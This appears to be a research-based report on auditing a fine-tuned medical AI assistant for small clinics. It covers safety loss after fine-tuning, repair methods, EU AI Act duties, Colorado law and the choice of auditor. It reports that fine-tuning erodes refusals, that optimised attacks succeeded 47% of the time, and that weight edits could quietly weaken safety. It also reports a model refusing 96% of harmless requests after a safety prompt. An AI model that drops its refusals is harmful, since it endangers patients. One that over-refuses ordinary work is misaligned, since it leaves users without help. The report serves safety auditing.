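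Refusals are also only a small part of what the clinics need, because most patients ask honest questions. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested how models respond when a patient's account contradicts the clinical findings. In one case, laboratory results pointed to alcohol-related liver disease but the patient denied drinking. Qwen3-8B reversed 27% of its initially correct judgments under such contradictions, and a medically fine-tuned version reversed 50% (14 of 28). With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain.

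The fine-tuned version was also the least consistent of the seven models tested when only the patient's demographic details changed. On cleanly written cases, all seven picked out between 92.5% and 95% of the relevant information, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed these weaknesses. At the clinics, a patient might insist that she stopped taking warfarin months ago, although her record shows a refill last week. A model that relies on her account could draft a reply recommending ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people taking warfarin.

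Truthfulness can change separately from refusals. In Paramkusham's experiments, Gemma-2 2B lost 10–13% of its TruthfulQA score after training on healthcare or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly after training on law or finance. An auditor can therefore infer little from a good result on one of these properties about the others.

### Can developers avoid or repair the loss?

The UltraMedical results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model less safe. At least one of those models also went through preference optimisation (further training on which of two answers is better), which may be part of the reason. Two studies from November 2026 offer more direct remedies, one by changing the training data and the other by altering the model after training.

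*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors. An automatic grader rated only 28% of the doctors' answers as relatively safe. Supposedly harmless training data, even when written by doctors, may therefore contain advice a developer would not want a model to copy.

The method gives every candidate example a weight. The model trains on the candidates together with a trusted set of answers that clinicians reviewed. Candidates that fit poorly with what the model is learning lose weight. An additional term keeps the weight from concentrating on a few examples, which would make the ranking of the others unreliable. The developer then keeps the 80% of candidates with the highest weights and fine-tunes the original model on them.

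When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all 25,000 candidate examples, 57.3% of its answers on a patient-safety test were safe, compared with 69.3% when they used only the selected examples. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 79.8% to 85.6%. Dropping a fifth of the candidates at random gave 62.9% for Llama and 81.8% for Qwen, so the selection accounts for only part of the improvement. These results compare fine-tuned models with each other, so they don't establish that either model kept all the safety it had before fine-tuning.

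The computation takes only about eight hours on one graphics card, but the trusted set contains 25,000 answers. At one minute each, a clinician would need more than 400 hours to review them, which is probably more than the clinics' small firm can manage.

The method's reliability is also uncertain because the study used a single random seed. The method beat its best competitor by 4.6 points for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen, but Fraser and colleagues saw a nine-point spread between seeds, although with other models and a different test. The experiments covered only single questions in English, so they do not show whether the benefit holds in longer conversations or for messages in Spanish.

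Improving safety can also reduce medical quality. In a further experiment, the team mixed the safety-oriented examples with unscreened medical ones. Raising the share of safety-oriented examples from half to all increased Llama's safe answers on the safety test from 55.6% to 74.7%, but lowered its medical quality score from 21.3% to 19.8%.

Adding "safety" data does not help if the examples teach the wrong behaviour. Paramkusham mixed answers from a general safety collection into the training data of the two models that had previously refused reliably. Their failure rate rose by another 9.6 percentage points on average, possibly because most of the added answers were helpful replies rather than refusals. Results also varied by chance, with three seeds in one configuration giving failure rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5%.

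Chhabra and colleagues repair a model after fine-tuning, without any further training. They take the refusal direction from the original model and write it into the fine-tuned one. If W is a table of weights in the fine-tuned model, the repaired version is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

Here r is the original model's refusal direction, W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the repair. A harmful request strongly activates W̃, so the added term pushes the model towards refusing. An ordinary question activates it much less, so the model's response should barely change.

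The repair was tested on five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma 2 (2024). Harmful medical requests succeeded against the medical Llama in 28.8% of cases before the repair and 11.6% afterwards. For the medical Gemma, the rate fell from 20.0% to 5.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the repair barely reduced the success rate of harmful finance requests against the finance Llama, and attacks with automatically optimised text still succeeded against that model 47% of the time.

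This method needs no clinician-reviewed examples, but the developer must have the weights of both models and adjust the settings for each new model. The tests don't show whether determined attackers could get around the repair, or whether it damages abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover. The most important limitation for the clinics is that the method targets refusals, so a repaired model could decline to name a fatal dose and still leave out a warfarin warning.

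Han and Takahashi offer a similar patch that a developer can extract once from a base model and attach to many of its derivatives. It raised the Llama group's average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. In the Qwen group, safety gains came with sharper drops in general ability or sharper rises in refusals of harmless requests. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it.

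The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly. When Nakao and Takemoto tried this on their 17 least safe models, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the smaller MedGemma model also refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Auditors therefore need to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones after any repair.

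### What can an application auditor reuse?

Fine-tuning does not change how the base model was developed, so the auditor of the clinics' assistant can reuse the model auditor's findings about the developer's training data, intended uses and risk management. That auditor first needs to confirm that the firm started from the exact version the model auditor examined, by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two files.

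Documentation of the training data can also guide new tests. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), refusals last better when the original safety training data are less similar to the fine-tuning data. If the developer's documents show that the safety training included many medication questions, the auditor of an assistant fine-tuned on medication questions has a reason to test its refusals more heavily.

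Findings about behaviour need new measurements. The following division is an inference from the experiments above, not a rule that anyone has validated.

| Finding from the model audit | Can the auditor reuse it? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, licence and intended use | Yes | Confirm the version of the base model |
| The model developer's risk management | Yes | Examine the firm's own practices separately |
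| Known weaknesses, such as drug interactions | As leads | Write test cases for each weakness |
| Refusal of harmful requests | No | Retest over several turns, and include harmless requests that sound similar |
| Truthfulness and equal treatment of patients | No | Retest with the kinds of message the clinics receive |
| Leakage of personal data | No | Retest, because the firm's own examples may contain personal details |

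The auditor can measure the effect of fine-tuning directly if the firm used low-rank adaptation and kept the added weights in a separate file. The firm switches those weights off, and the auditor sends the same messages, with the same prompts and leaflets, to both versions of the model.

Suppose the auditor sends 300 difficult messages to both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Both models write an unacceptable draft for nine of the messages, only the base model does for six, and only the fine-tuned model does for 30. The failure rate is 5% for the base model and 13% for the fine-tuned one, a difference of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 12). A pharmacist would need 30 hours to grade all 600 drafts at three minutes each.

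The clinics should base their decision on the 39 failures of the version they use, however well the base model performed. The firm can use the comparison to look for causes. Gaps in its training examples might explain the 30 failures that appeared only after fine-tuning, while fixing the nine shared failures may require a better filter or a different base model. If the firm then retrains the assistant, the auditor must rerun the behavioural tests on the new weights.

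## Who is legally responsible, the developer or the deployer?

When the clinics' software firm retrains the assistant and makes it less safe, the EU AI Act makes the firm responsible for most of the necessary checks if the assistant counts as high-risk. The Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Here the firm is the provider and the clinics are the deployers. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which has separate rules. A deployer can also become a provider, sometimes without realizing it.

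Authorities enforce these duties through orders and fines. An injured patient's right to compensation from the firm or the clinics depends mainly on product liability and negligence law.

### Is the application high-risk?

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two routes into the high-risk category. Annex III lists purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the rules on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

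Drafting replies to patients is not among the Annex III purposes, so the clinics' assistant would be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needs outside assessment. Whether it is one depends largely on the purpose the firm states. Software sold to advise which painkillers are safe for a patient, based on her record, is probably such a device. Software sold to improve the tone of replies nurses have already written probably isn't, and the high-risk duties would then not apply to the firm or the clinics. The example below assumes that the assistant is a high-risk medical device.

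### What must providers and deployers do?

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training and test data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and have a quality-management system. It must design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Before selling the system, the provider completes a *conformity assessment*, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, the provider must monitor its performance, correct faults and report serious incidents.

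In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Small companies can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and many can also simplify parts of their quality-management system. The safety requirements for the product remain the same.

Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list:

- They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
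- To the extent that they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- They must monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Under these duties, responsibility for a missing warfarin warning depends on the cause. If the base model is weak on drug interactions, the firm should have found and managed that risk. If the clinics' record system exports only ten medicines and omits the warfarin, the clinics may have breached their input-data duty. They may also have breached their oversight duty if the nurse is qualified to catch the mistake but has only thirty seconds to review each draft.

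Article 26 does not require the clinics to find out whether some groups of patients receive worse replies than others. The closest duty is the *fundamental rights impact assessment* in Article 27. Before first using a system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could affect, what harm might follow and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority. The deployer carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to test the system.

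Few deployers have this duty. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, lists public authorities, and organisations that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Article 27 also covers private organisations that provide public services, which could include the clinics. The duty applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so a public hospital has to assess the effects of software that shortlists nurses for jobs, but not those of a medical device that advises patients on warfarin. Data protection law may still require an assessment of the device. When a system needs both assessments, the hospital can reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment for Article 27.

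### How does a deployer become the provider?

Article 25 sets out three ways in which another organisation can take over the provider's duties.

*Rebranding* means putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. If the clinics offered the assistant to neighbouring practices under their own name, they would become its provider even if they changed none of the software. A contract can leave the provider's duties with the firm, so the clinics should settle this before they rebrand the assistant.

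An organisation also becomes the provider if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the software to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the vendor's original assessment did not cover these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification and make the retailer the provider.

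The third way is *repurposing*, or changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. This matters most for general-purpose products, because a customer can repurpose one with a few lines of instructions.

In all three cases, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this cooperation includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The European Union also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that does so anyway could have all of a provider's duties but no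 right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

### A recruiting tool and a general assistant

Schnurr illustrates repurposing with a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Filtering job applications is an Annex III purpose, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the vendor's model is unchanged.

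If the company uses the tool for its own hiring, it is both provider and deployer. It must write the technical documentation, test the tool's accuracy, assess its conformity and register it in an EU database. It must also train the recruiters who oversee the tool.

In a less clear variant, the company licenses the same chat system for all staff to use as a general assistant. HR employees still rank the candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr considers it uncertain whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

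There are good arguments both for and against treating the system as high-risk. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in instructions, marketing and technical documents, and here nobody has described the system as a recruiting tool. The Act also lets a provider classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system only prepares material for a human assessment and poses no significant risk. Summarising a CV could fit that description. But the exception does not apply to systems that profile people, and a table comparing candidates' strengths comes close to profiling.

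The assistant's influence also depends on what the recruiters read. If 200 people apply and a recruiter reads only the summaries, leaving out the reason for a mother's two-year career break may decide her application, even though a human ranked it. The assistant has much less influence if the recruiter reads every CV in full and uses the summaries only to find their place again.

Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. A high threshold would let employers use AI in hiring without anyone having to test it for that purpose. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, an employer could accept the provider's duties and test the assistant properly, or forbid staff to use it to compare candidates. A written ban has little value unless someone checks that recruiters follow it.

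Responsibility is even harder to assign when software acts with little supervision. Schnurr describes a vendor that adds planning and tool use to its general assistant, which then contributes to a high-risk purpose although no one deployed it for that. Article 25 is written on the assumption that someone chose the new purpose. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to connected AI systems that coordinate their actions to serve a high-risk purpose. The draft helps determine whether the combined system is high-risk, but not which company is its provider.

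### Does fine-tuning make the firm a model provider?

The clinics' firm is the provider of the assistant because it markets the assistant. A separate test determines whether it is also the provider of the fine-tuned model inside the assistant.

The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company generally meets this test, and becomes the provider of the modified model, if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* stresses that this threshold is only indicative. The guidelines do not bind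 the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at

6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose the clinics' base model, with 8 billion parameters, learned from 15 trillion tokens. The figures are then:

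- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One-third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The firm's fine-tuning uses about 1/100,000 of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. This assumes 50 million training tokens, a generous estimate, since five passes through 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each come to 12.5 million. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, far more text than any group of pharmacists could write.

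A firm that cannot find or estimate the original figure can use a fixed threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as one-third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and one-third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The clinics' firm would still be below the lower threshold by a factor of about 14,000.

### Is computing power a fair measure?

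Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Even a small fine-tune can weaken a model's refusals, and Chhabra and colleagues strengthened them by editing weights, without further training. An edit in the opposite direction could make a model less safe while adding almost nothing to the computing power counted under the one-third rule. A company could also use enormous computing power to teach a model a new language and leave its refusals much as they were.

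A test based on behaviour would require regulators to agree on which behaviour counts and how to score it. It could also give two firms with the same data and method different legal duties by chance, because a new random seed alone can make a model safer or less safe. By contrast, a firm can calculate how much computing power it will use before it starts, and an authority can check the calculation.

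Crossing the threshold also adds few duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that becomes a provider in this way needs to document only its own changes and the new training data. Providers must evaluate models for dangerous behaviour only if the models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The clinics' base model falls well below that level, so even its original developer is not required to do this. If the Commission lowered the threshold for modifiers, it would get more paperwork from small firms but no new tests of their models' refusals.

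The one-third rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must document a model, but it doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model needs a new audit. The duty to test the clinics' assistant comes from the rules on high-risk systems, which apply however little computing power the firm used. The gap is in applications outside the high-risk category. If the firm published its fine-tuned weights and someone built a general wellness chatbot on them, the Act's model and high-risk rules might not require anyone to check whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

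### What must suppliers tell the provider?

To test the assistant properly, the firm needs information from the model developer. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to document the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data for the companies that build on it. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt if they do not charge for the model and they publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still have to publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy.

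For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) also requires the provider and each supplier of a model, tool or service to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if those models are open-source. On a literal reading, the developer of the clinics' base model should have a written agreement with the small firm.

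Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a provider cannot make an agreement with a supplier that it can't identify or that doesn't know anyone is using its product. He proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts. For example, if the firm rented its model through a cloud company, it would ask the cloud company, which would ask the model developer. Article 25(4) barely covers the second request, so the cloud company would need its own contract with the developer.

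Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would exempt a search engine that another company's AI agent happens to consult. But it would probably also exempt a developer whose model the provider simply downloaded, although legislators deliberately kept open-source general-purpose models within the duty. CERRE, the think tank that published the proposal, received support or input for the project from members including Apple and Microsoft, which both supply AI products. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for his conclusions.

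As Schnurr reads the Act, a provider's request has to be necessary for a specific duty, and the provider can justify asking for more when a component affects the system's risks more strongly. The firm would therefore have a strong case for asking about the model's known errors on drug interactions and a weak one for asking about the developer's future products. For trade secrets, he suggests that a trusted third party could verify the information and report the result without disclosing the details. An independent auditor could do this if the contracts allow it.

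The clinics are in a weaker position because Article 25(4) entitles only providers to this help. As deployers, the clinics receive instructions for use, which must describe matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks, but they have no general right to see the firm's fine-tuning data or search logs. If they want an auditor to trace why a reply lacked a warning, they should get access to both written into the contract before they subscribe.

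### Who checks the system before it goes on sale?

Most stand-alone high-risk systems need no outside check before sale. For every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system through what the Act calls *internal control*, which is a first-party audit in auditing terms. The company with the recruiting tool would therefore check that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, examine its technical documentation, confirm that it developed the tool as documented, and declare the tool compliant.

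An outside assessment comes from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products under EU law. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. The rules differ by type of system.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as recruiting tools | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
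| Biometric systems, such as facial identification or emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The standards in the second row are *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Act presumes that systems conforming to them meet the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. Unless the others are published in time or the Commission adopts substitute specifications, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body.

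The amended Article 43(3) contains the current rule for medical devices and other Annex I products. The *Article 43* page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act still shows the old wording, under a notice that the law has changed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

Under both versions, the AI requirements are part of the ordinary product assessment, so the firm would not need a separate procedure for its device. The amended paragraph adds an assessment of the firm's quality-management system for AI and applies the rules on supervising that system after approval, including periodic audits by the notified body. These audits mainly examine how the firm works, but the notified body may also run further tests on the product.

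The amendment also addresses a likely shortage of assessors. Bodies that already assess medical devices may check the AI requirements without a separate designation under the AI Act if authorities have verified certain aspects of their independence and competence, but they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. The amendment clarifies that manufacturers do not have to use a notified body just because a product contains high-risk AI. Where the product law lets them rely on harmonised standards instead, they may still do so if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

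As a result, an outside body will probably assess the clinics' assistant before it is sold, while software that rejects job applicants across a whole country may be sold after an assessment only by its maker. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What about systems already in use?

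Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaces earlier application dates that fell in 2026 and 2027. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

A high-risk system put on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly. If the firm launches the assistant in 2027 and makes no significant design changes, private clinics could still be using it years later without these duties, although medical device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The delay gives firms time to prepare, but also a reason to launch early and postpone improvements that would bring the system under the new rules.

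### How does Colorado divide the duties?

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, along with annual impact assessments, but the state replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) still gave that date in late August.

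Colorado's new law applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision about a person. Developers must give deployers technical documentation. Deployers must tell people that they use such technology and explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that people can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But many industries are exempt, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments.

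The clinics' assistant would probably fall outside this law, because a reply about ibuprofen is not a decision about whether someone receives care. A covered employer that used software to screen nurses' applications would have to explain a rejection to the nurse. She might learn from the explanation that the software had misread her qualifications, but not whether the software rejected older applicants more often.

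## Who is able to do the audit when the deployer has few resources?

No organisation is well placed to audit the clinics' assistant alone. The clinics hold the patient records but employ no statistician. The software firm knows the model but profits from a good result, and an outside auditor who did everything could cost more than five clinics can pay. A workable arrangement is for the firm to test the product, clinical staff to grade real replies, and an outsider whom the firm did not choose to set the criteria and check the grading. Deployers that use the same product can share part of the outsider's fee.

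### How many deployers test what they buy?

The best evidence comes from US hospitals, most of which have far more staff than a group of five clinics. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of readmission. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) quotes Nong's concern that hospitals without these advantages buy off-the-shelf models, which developers may have designed for very different patients.

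The 44% figure probably leaves out hospitals that did some testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) is a US government brief based on the same survey. It reports that 44% of hospitals had tested most or all of their models for bias and another 29% had tested some or a few. By 2024, the share that tested most or all models had risen to 57% for bias and 71% for accuracy, but independent hospitals had hardly improved.

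| Hospitals that tested most or all of their predictive models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |

In 2024, the gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals was 35 percentage points, while the gap between large and small hospitals was only nine. A small hospital may therefore be able to test its models if it can call on a larger organisation's staff. These comparisons do not adjust for other differences, though, and hospitals in health systems may also be richer or use better software.

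The survey question also let hospitals count tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a member hospital could report a central team's work even if nobody had run tests on data from its own patients. Of the respondents, who were typically chief information officers, 21% did not know whether their hospital tested for bias.

Generative AI has since spread quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used it in 2025, and 42% used it to write patient-portal messages. Critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI but about as likely to use generative AI, after adjustment for other differences. In the 2024 survey, 47% of critical access hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of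 them for bias, compared with 60% of other hospitals. Critical access hospitals that use generative AI now also have to check free text, which is harder than testing predictions.

Small hospitals also seem to set aside less money for AI governance. Advisory Board (2025) reports on a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market-research company. The median small hospital allotted 2.3% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety to AI governance, compared with 6.8% for large health systems. A market-research survey of this size is weak evidence for the exact figures. If they are roughly right, the gap in the amount of money is even wider, because small hospitals have smaller budgets.

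### What does an outside audit cost?

Few auditors publish prices, but BSI, a British certification company, does. Its *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what it would charge to assess an AI system under the EU AI Act, although BSI was still waiting for authorisation when it published the list that October. Suppose the clinics' software firm needed three days of assessment for its quality-management system and the minimum three days for its technical documentation.

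| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Application fee, up to ten sites | €6,535 |
| Technical documentation, data and model: 3 days at €4,356 | €13,068 |
| Quality-management system: 3 days at €2,390 | €7,170 |
| Annual management fee, lowest tier | €2,720 |
| Total | €29,493 |
| Total after the 15% discount for small companies | about €25,070 |

The list applies to the Act's own assessment procedure. A medical device goes through the device procedure instead, so these prices are only a guide to what the firm would pay.

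Official estimates are lower. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats figures from 2021, which put the maximum cost of complying with the Act at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures. Some high-risk systems would need a further €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The same document says that no reliable calculations existed yet because most of the Act had not begun to apply. BSI's prices suggest that the verification estimate was too low, at least for a firm that needs six days of an assessor's time.

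A firm with no quality-management system would pay much more. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. A firm that already makes medical devices should have most of such a system in place.

The firm pays all these costs and can spread them over its customers. With 50 customers, the €25,070 comes to about €500 each. But the clinics would still need someone to check what their own patients receive. A pharmacist would need 55 hours to grade 1,100 drafts, which would cost €3,300 at €60 an hour.

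### Five possible auditors

The following ratings are for the clinics' assistant and would differ for another application. They are judgements, since nobody has compared the five candidates in an experiment.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Knowledge of the field | Cost to the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinics | Low: they chose the product | Full for records, messages and edits; limited for the model | Strong on patients, weak on models and statistics | Staff time |
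| The software firm | Very low: it sells the product | Full for the model, prompts and logs | Strong on software, uneven on medicine | Small, and usually hidden in the subscription |
| A hired third party | Depends on who chooses and pays | Whatever the contracts grant | Varies widely | Thousands of euros or more |
| A public body | High | Strong where the law lets it demand evidence | Strong on regulated products, with little time for each one | Little or nothing |
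| Researchers or civil society | Usually high | Poor without a data agreement | Often strong on one type of harm or one group of patients | Little or nothing |

Small clinics can do more of the audit than one might expect, because they already have the most useful evidence. A pharmacist doesn't need to understand neural networks to see that a reply to a patient on warfarin should have warned against ibuprofen. Lack of independence is a bigger problem than lack of technical knowledge, especially if the pharmacist who recommended the assistant also evaluates it.

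The software firm can test most cheaply and repair what it finds. It can also compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, which nobody else can do without its help. But its tests can't settle whether the assistant is good enough, because the firm would lose customers if it found that the assistant wasn't. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that internal auditing easily turns into "safety-washing", in which a company displays its audits to look careful. They were writing mainly about developers of the most advanced models, but a small firm that depends on one product may have an even stronger motive to do this.

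Hiring an outsider does not remove this conflict, because an auditor who wants the firm's business again next year has a reason to be lenient. The clinics can reduce the problem by choosing the auditor themselves, agreeing a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and refusing anyone who also sells the firm consulting or software. They would still struggle to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Manheim and colleagues want a standing board to set and update audit standards, as independent bodies already do in accounting and aviation. Until such a board exists for AI, the clinics could ask a candidate for an earlier report with the names removed, and check that it states the sample size, defines a serious error and includes at least one unwelcome finding.

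A public body has no product to sell and can sometimes compel a company to open its files, but it can't examine every small deployer. Its inspectors are more useful for work that deployers can't do themselves, such as investigating a product after several clinics report similar injuries.

University researchers and patient groups may notice harms that the other candidates miss. An organisation for older patients would probably ask whether people can follow the instructions, not only whether the instructions are correct. But researchers choose subjects that interest them and publish on their own schedule, so the clinics can't rely on them to do an audit. They would also need a formal agreement before seeing patients' messages.

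### When should a public body do the audit?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for a general rule by studying nine established auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. Three cover cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, government contractors and electricity networks. The others cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, large online platforms, companies' annual reports and financial securities. For each regime, the researchers rated features of the industry and of the audit, then compared the ratings with how much of the auditing a public body does.

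Public bodies were more involved in auditing where the potential harm was large and uncertain, where checking a company's claims was costly, where the auditor had to see sensitive information, and where a few companies dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, a public body judges the evidence itself. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for that, and they are less dangerous and easier to test, so private organisations do most of the checking.

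From these cases the team derived three steps:

1. *Criticality.* Decide how much independence the audit needs, given the size and uncertainty of the risk, the difficulty of checking and the sensitivity of the information. The company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test procedure is standardised.
2. *Efficiency.* Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them at reasonable cost. A large number of audits favours private auditors.
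3. *Suitable auditors.* Match these needs to one of four types of auditor: a public body, a private auditor whom a public body appoints, a private auditor whom the company selects, or the company's own staff.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in testing the most advanced AI models for critical risks, especially where the tester needs access to the model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could examine the developers' governance and security and run standard benchmarks. The team estimates that a public body in a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff for this.

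The paper deliberately excludes audits of products built on a model, so applying it to the clinics goes beyond what the team claimed. At the first step, an error by the assistant normally harms one patient and can't cause a national disaster. But it could kill that patient, no standard test exists for drafted medication advice, and the auditor has to read medical records. Under the paper's rule, the firm should not choose its auditor. At the second step, a public body could not audit every small application because there are so many and their makers are scattered.

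These answers conflict, and a private auditor appointed by a public body reconciles them best. A health authority could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to the firm. The auditor would then depend on the authority for future work, so it would have a reason to audit carefully, and the authority would not need its own staff for every case. Stein and colleagues caution that many publicly appointed auditors currently still have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting, and that public tendering can be slow.

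The argument for large public testing teams applies less well here. It assumes that there are only a few developers, that test results could help someone build a weapon, and that there is public attention, which makes it easier for governments to fund inspectors. Attention was measured by counting news results, and an assistant that drafts replies about ibuprofen will get few.

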